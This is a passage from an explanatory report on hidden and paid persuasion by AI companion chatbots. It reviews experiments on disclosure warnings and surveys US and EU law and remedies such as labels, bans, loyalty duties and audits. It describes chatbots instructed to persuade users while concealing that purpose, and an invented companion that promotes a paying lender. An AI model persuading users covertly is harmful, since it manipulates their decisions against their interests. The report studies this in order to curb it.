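The percentage averages over topics on which unwarned people moved by very different amounts, and in absolute terms the warnings removed only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who start with a strong opinion also tend to give a milder answer the second time, so part of the movement in every group was probably not persuasion, which would make the warning look weaker than it was. But the warning could also look stronger than it was if people who had just read about manipulation were reluctant to admit that it worked on them.

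A British experiment found a similar reduction. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that was promoting one of 60 policies. People who saw no notice moved by 12.6 points, and people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved by 13.1. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and moved by 6.3. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, which is probably why the label alone did not reduce the effect.

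People who had read the instructions argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. They did not leave the conversation sooner, but the researchers required at least two rounds of chat, whereas a real user could close the app at any time.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about political bias. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. People who had read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed changed their minds 23 percent less than people who had read nothing. The reduction was 28 percent when the warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party.

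| What people read beforehand | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| This is an AI | None detected |
| AI may be biased despite its makers' efforts | None detected |
| This AI leans towards the party you oppose | 23 to 28% |
| AI can have motives and can be prompted to manipulate | 46% |
| This chatbot has instructions to persuade you and hide it | About 50% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the notices that worked all gave people a reason to think the chatbot might be taking a side, as persuasion knowledge theory predicts.

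Such warnings also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful, yet the stronger bias message reduced the share of people completely reversing their mistaken belief, from 34 to 22 percent. It also slightly lowered their trust in chatbots. A landlords' association might therefore weaken the effect of Robin's accurate advice about a rent cap just by telling Dana that Robin's maker supports the other party.

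### Why the label did little for book buyers

In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning left most of the chatbot's influence in place. The contrast with politics may be smaller than it looks, because the confidence interval for the label's effect includes a fall of 15 percentage points, or 44 percent of the 34 points that persuasion added.

If the difference is real, the task may explain part of it. In the American experiments, the chatbots mostly argued against things people already believed, and the warning gave them another reason to resist. Someone choosing a novel has no belief to defend and has asked for a suggestion. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the British chatbot argued for its policy regardless of people's views, and the researchers found no sign that their disclosure worked less well on those who already supported the policy. The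 sponsored books were also no worse on average than the others, so a shopper had little to gain by avoiding them. The wording differed too, since "promote" describes what any shop does and "manipulate" sounds like an attack. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing book buyers Orchinik and Rand's warning and showing people in a political conversation a label that names a sponsor.

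There is no evidence that either kind of notice keeps working over months of use. The political experiments measured attitudes right after one conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure. The eight-week experiment on basic income cannot settle this, because everyone in it had read the same warning on the consent form. A warning Dana read when she installed Robin would be eight months old by the time the loan came up. If the warning appeared every evening, she would probably stop reading it. A notice beside the recommendation itself, such as "this lender pays Robin's maker $40 if you apply", seems more likely to keep working, because she would see it only when it mattered.

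### Which laws reach a paid recommendation

Suppose a lender secretly pays Robin's operator, as in the invented example, and a regulator or a user finds out.

| Law | Does it reach the payment? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | No | An injured user must prove a violation, but the law has no advertising rule to violate |
| New York's companion law (2025) | No | The attorney general must prove a missing safety protocol or AI notice |
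| California's SB 1119 (2026) | For children, and for adults only in some apps | A prosecutor must prove a violation; a child or parent must also prove actual harm |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only in serious cases | The authority must prove manipulation or deception that distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| EU directive on unfair commercial practices | Yes | The authority or consumer must prove a hidden commercial purpose that is likely to change an average consumer's decision |
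| EU regulation on political advertising | No, since a loan is not political | For a political message, the authority must prove that it is a political advertisement and lacks the required notices |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must prove that the practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice; it need not prove intent |

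The two 2025 state laws are mainly about safety. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York requires a similar protocol and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It might therefore not cover a general assistant that never asks such questions, even if someone confides in it every night.

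### California's limits on advertising to children

In September 2026, California's governor approved a stricter law for children, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law". Its main duties begin in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) bars operators from using personal information from a child's chats to target advertising. They may use the child's age, rough location and device, and any interest in a product that the child expresses during the session, but they must label every advertisement. A 15-year-old who says she wants running shoes could therefore see a labelled advertisement for shoes. If she says she hates her body, the operator may not use that to sell her a diet plan.

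Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child to buy things to keep the relationship going, simulating romantic interest, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, the companion may not use memories of earlier conversations. These rules limit the bond between child and companion as well as a sponsor's use of it.

The rule against improper advertising during a chat exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests, which are the kind the book-selling chatbots made so effectively. The separate labelling duty has no such exemption, so an operator would probably still have to label a paid recommendation, unless a court decided that a sentence in a reply is not an advertisement "displayed" to the child.

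The law requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections for children. Dana is an adult, so it would help her indirectly, if Robin's operator chose the second option. The choice matters to much of the industry. Rijo cites a finding that 60 percent of 4,346 companion apps had store age ratings that allowed minors.

### European rules on manipulation and hidden advertising

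Figueroa considers the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques a poor remedy, partly because it depends on bad intent, which a company can deny. But the ban also covers deceptive techniques that distort behaviour, even if that was not the objective. The bigger obstacle is that the ban requires significant harm, which would exclude an overpriced mattress, though perhaps not a loan that ruined Dana. The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. That might cover serious poverty, but the Act does not list loneliness.

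Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their plain label to test this approach, and it did not reduce persuasion.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices fits Robin much better. Under Article 7, a trader misleads consumers by hiding a commercial purpose that is not clear from the context, if this is likely to change their decision. This applies even if every statement about the product is true. But the operator's lawyers could cite the e-book experiment, in which disclosure did not significantly change what people chose, and argue that hiding the sponsor made no difference. The directive also lists practices that are unfair whatever their effect, including undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results.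 The lawyers' defence would fail if a court put a companion's recommendation in either category.

Data protection law can limit how an operator uses what people confide in a companion. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, giving users unclear information and failing to check ages. Companies must be able to show that they use personal data lawfully, which helps a regulator. But the law would do little about an operator that recommended the same lender to everyone, because that would not require using anyone's personal data.

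An EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, and requires an explanation when personal data are used to choose who receives them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that it does not govern AI chatbots. But it seems to cover paid messages delivered by a chatbot, because it defines political advertising as messages spread "by any means", normally for payment. It is less likely to cover an owner who slants a chatbot's answers without a sponsor or a campaign. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the regulation.

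### American rules on endorsements and deception

The FTC's endorsement guides call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight it gives the endorsement. Since 2023, the guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be people, which plausibly includes a companion with a name and a personality. The guides are not binding law, so the FTC would have to bring a case under its general power over deceptive practices. Dana could not sue under the FTC Act herself, though state consumer laws might let her sue.

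The penalties for breaking the rule are weaker than the rule itself. Figueroa notes that in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of recovering money for consumers, although the agency can still write specific rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has shown interest in companions, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement.

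The FTC polices commerce, so election law would cover a hidden payment to argue against Dana's rent cap. Federal rules require disclaimers on many paid online messages about federal candidates, but the rent cap is a ballot measure, so disclosure would depend on state law. An owner who promotes his own views without payment has no sponsor to disclose, and the First Amendment probably protects much of what he does.

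### Should companions carry advertising at all?

Figueroa argues that people judge what they hear partly by its setting. They do not expect a sales pitch from a companion, so an advertisement phrased as concern for them misleads them about what kind of conversation they are having. On this view, promotion inside the conversation can breach consumer protection law even if the product is good and the claims are accurate. Figueroa condemns undisclosed promotion in particular, but he proposes keeping all advertising, disclosed or not, out of the dialogue.

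His American precedents support disclosure better than they support a ban. One is a 2010 law against signing up online shoppers with a second company, without their knowledge, right after a purchase. The law allows the second sale if the company discloses its terms and gets the buyer's express consent. The other is the FTC's 1997 complaint about Joe Camel, the cartoon that advertised cigarettes. The FTC dropped the case two years later, after tobacco companies had agreed with the states to stop using cartoons, so there was never a ruling on the theory.

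If most companions carried advertising, users would come to expect it, which would weaken Figueroa's argument. He therefore wants regulators to act before the business model becomes established.

Defenders of advertising reply that a labelled advertisement for a lawful product is lawful speech. The US Supreme Court generally allows governments to restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. It gives them more freedom to require factual disclosures. A court reviewing a ban would therefore consider whether a label could achieve the same purpose. The e-book experiment suggests that it could not, but the political experiments suggest that a blunter warning might. Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida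 declined to hold that it did, and the parties later settled.

The other defence is that advertising pays for free access. Rijo cites research finding that fewer than 5 percent of companion users subscribe, so a ban on all advertising could make many free services close or charge. Figueroa's ban would be less costly, because operators could still sell labelled space beside the conversation, as OpenAI does. They would lose only the extra money that advertising inside the dialogue might bring.

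### Comparing the remedies

Labels cost little and are the easiest remedy to defend in court. The experiments suggest that a useful label would disclose who is paying and what the chatbot has been told to do, not just that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a label depends on what the company reports, so they argue that disclosures should be binding and auditable.

A ban on advertising in companion conversations would be simpler to enforce than a labelling rule, because any payment for a recommendation would break it and nobody would have to judge whether a label was clear enough. It would be hard to decide which conversations the ban covers, because many people confide in ChatGPT and also use it to shop, sometimes in the same conversation. Banning payment for anything a chatbot recommends would avoid that problem, but it would also prohibit labelled product listings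 that many shoppers may find useful.

A duty of loyalty would go furthest. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not use people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. This duty could cover Robin leaving out the sister's spare room or prolonging conversations for profit, even with no sponsor involved. But Dana would have to show what a loyal companion would have told her, and the advice to move may have been good. Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company that depends on advertising can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

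Financial advice offers a narrower model. Since 2013, Britain has banned advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommend. The ban removed a conflict of interest without requiring a court to decide what was best for each client. Some people with small savings then found advice too expensive, and companies object that a similar ban would make chatbots that are now free too expensive for some users.

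Giving auditors access doesn't change the conversation itself, but it makes the other remedies enforceable. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an earlier draft of California's law for children would have sent every audit report to the attorney general and given researchers anonymised data from the audits. According to its official summary, the final law lets the attorney general obtain a report "for cause" and keeps it confidential. The summary doesn't mention access for researchers. Business groups had objected to the cost of compliance, especially for startups, but outside audits are also most likely to miss sold influence in small apps.

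The earlier example of Robin's operator shows why detection matters. With $100,000 a year in fees and $6 million in subscriptions at risk, the deal was profitable if the chance of detection was below 1.7 percent. If California extended SB 243's damages of $1,000 to hidden advertising, the 2,500 users who applied for the loan could claim $2.5 million in total. The threshold would then fall to about 1.2 percent, so the deal would still be profitable at a 1 percent chance of detection. If auditors raised that chance to 10 percent, the operator would expect to lose $600,000 in subscriptions for its $100,000 fee, even without damages.
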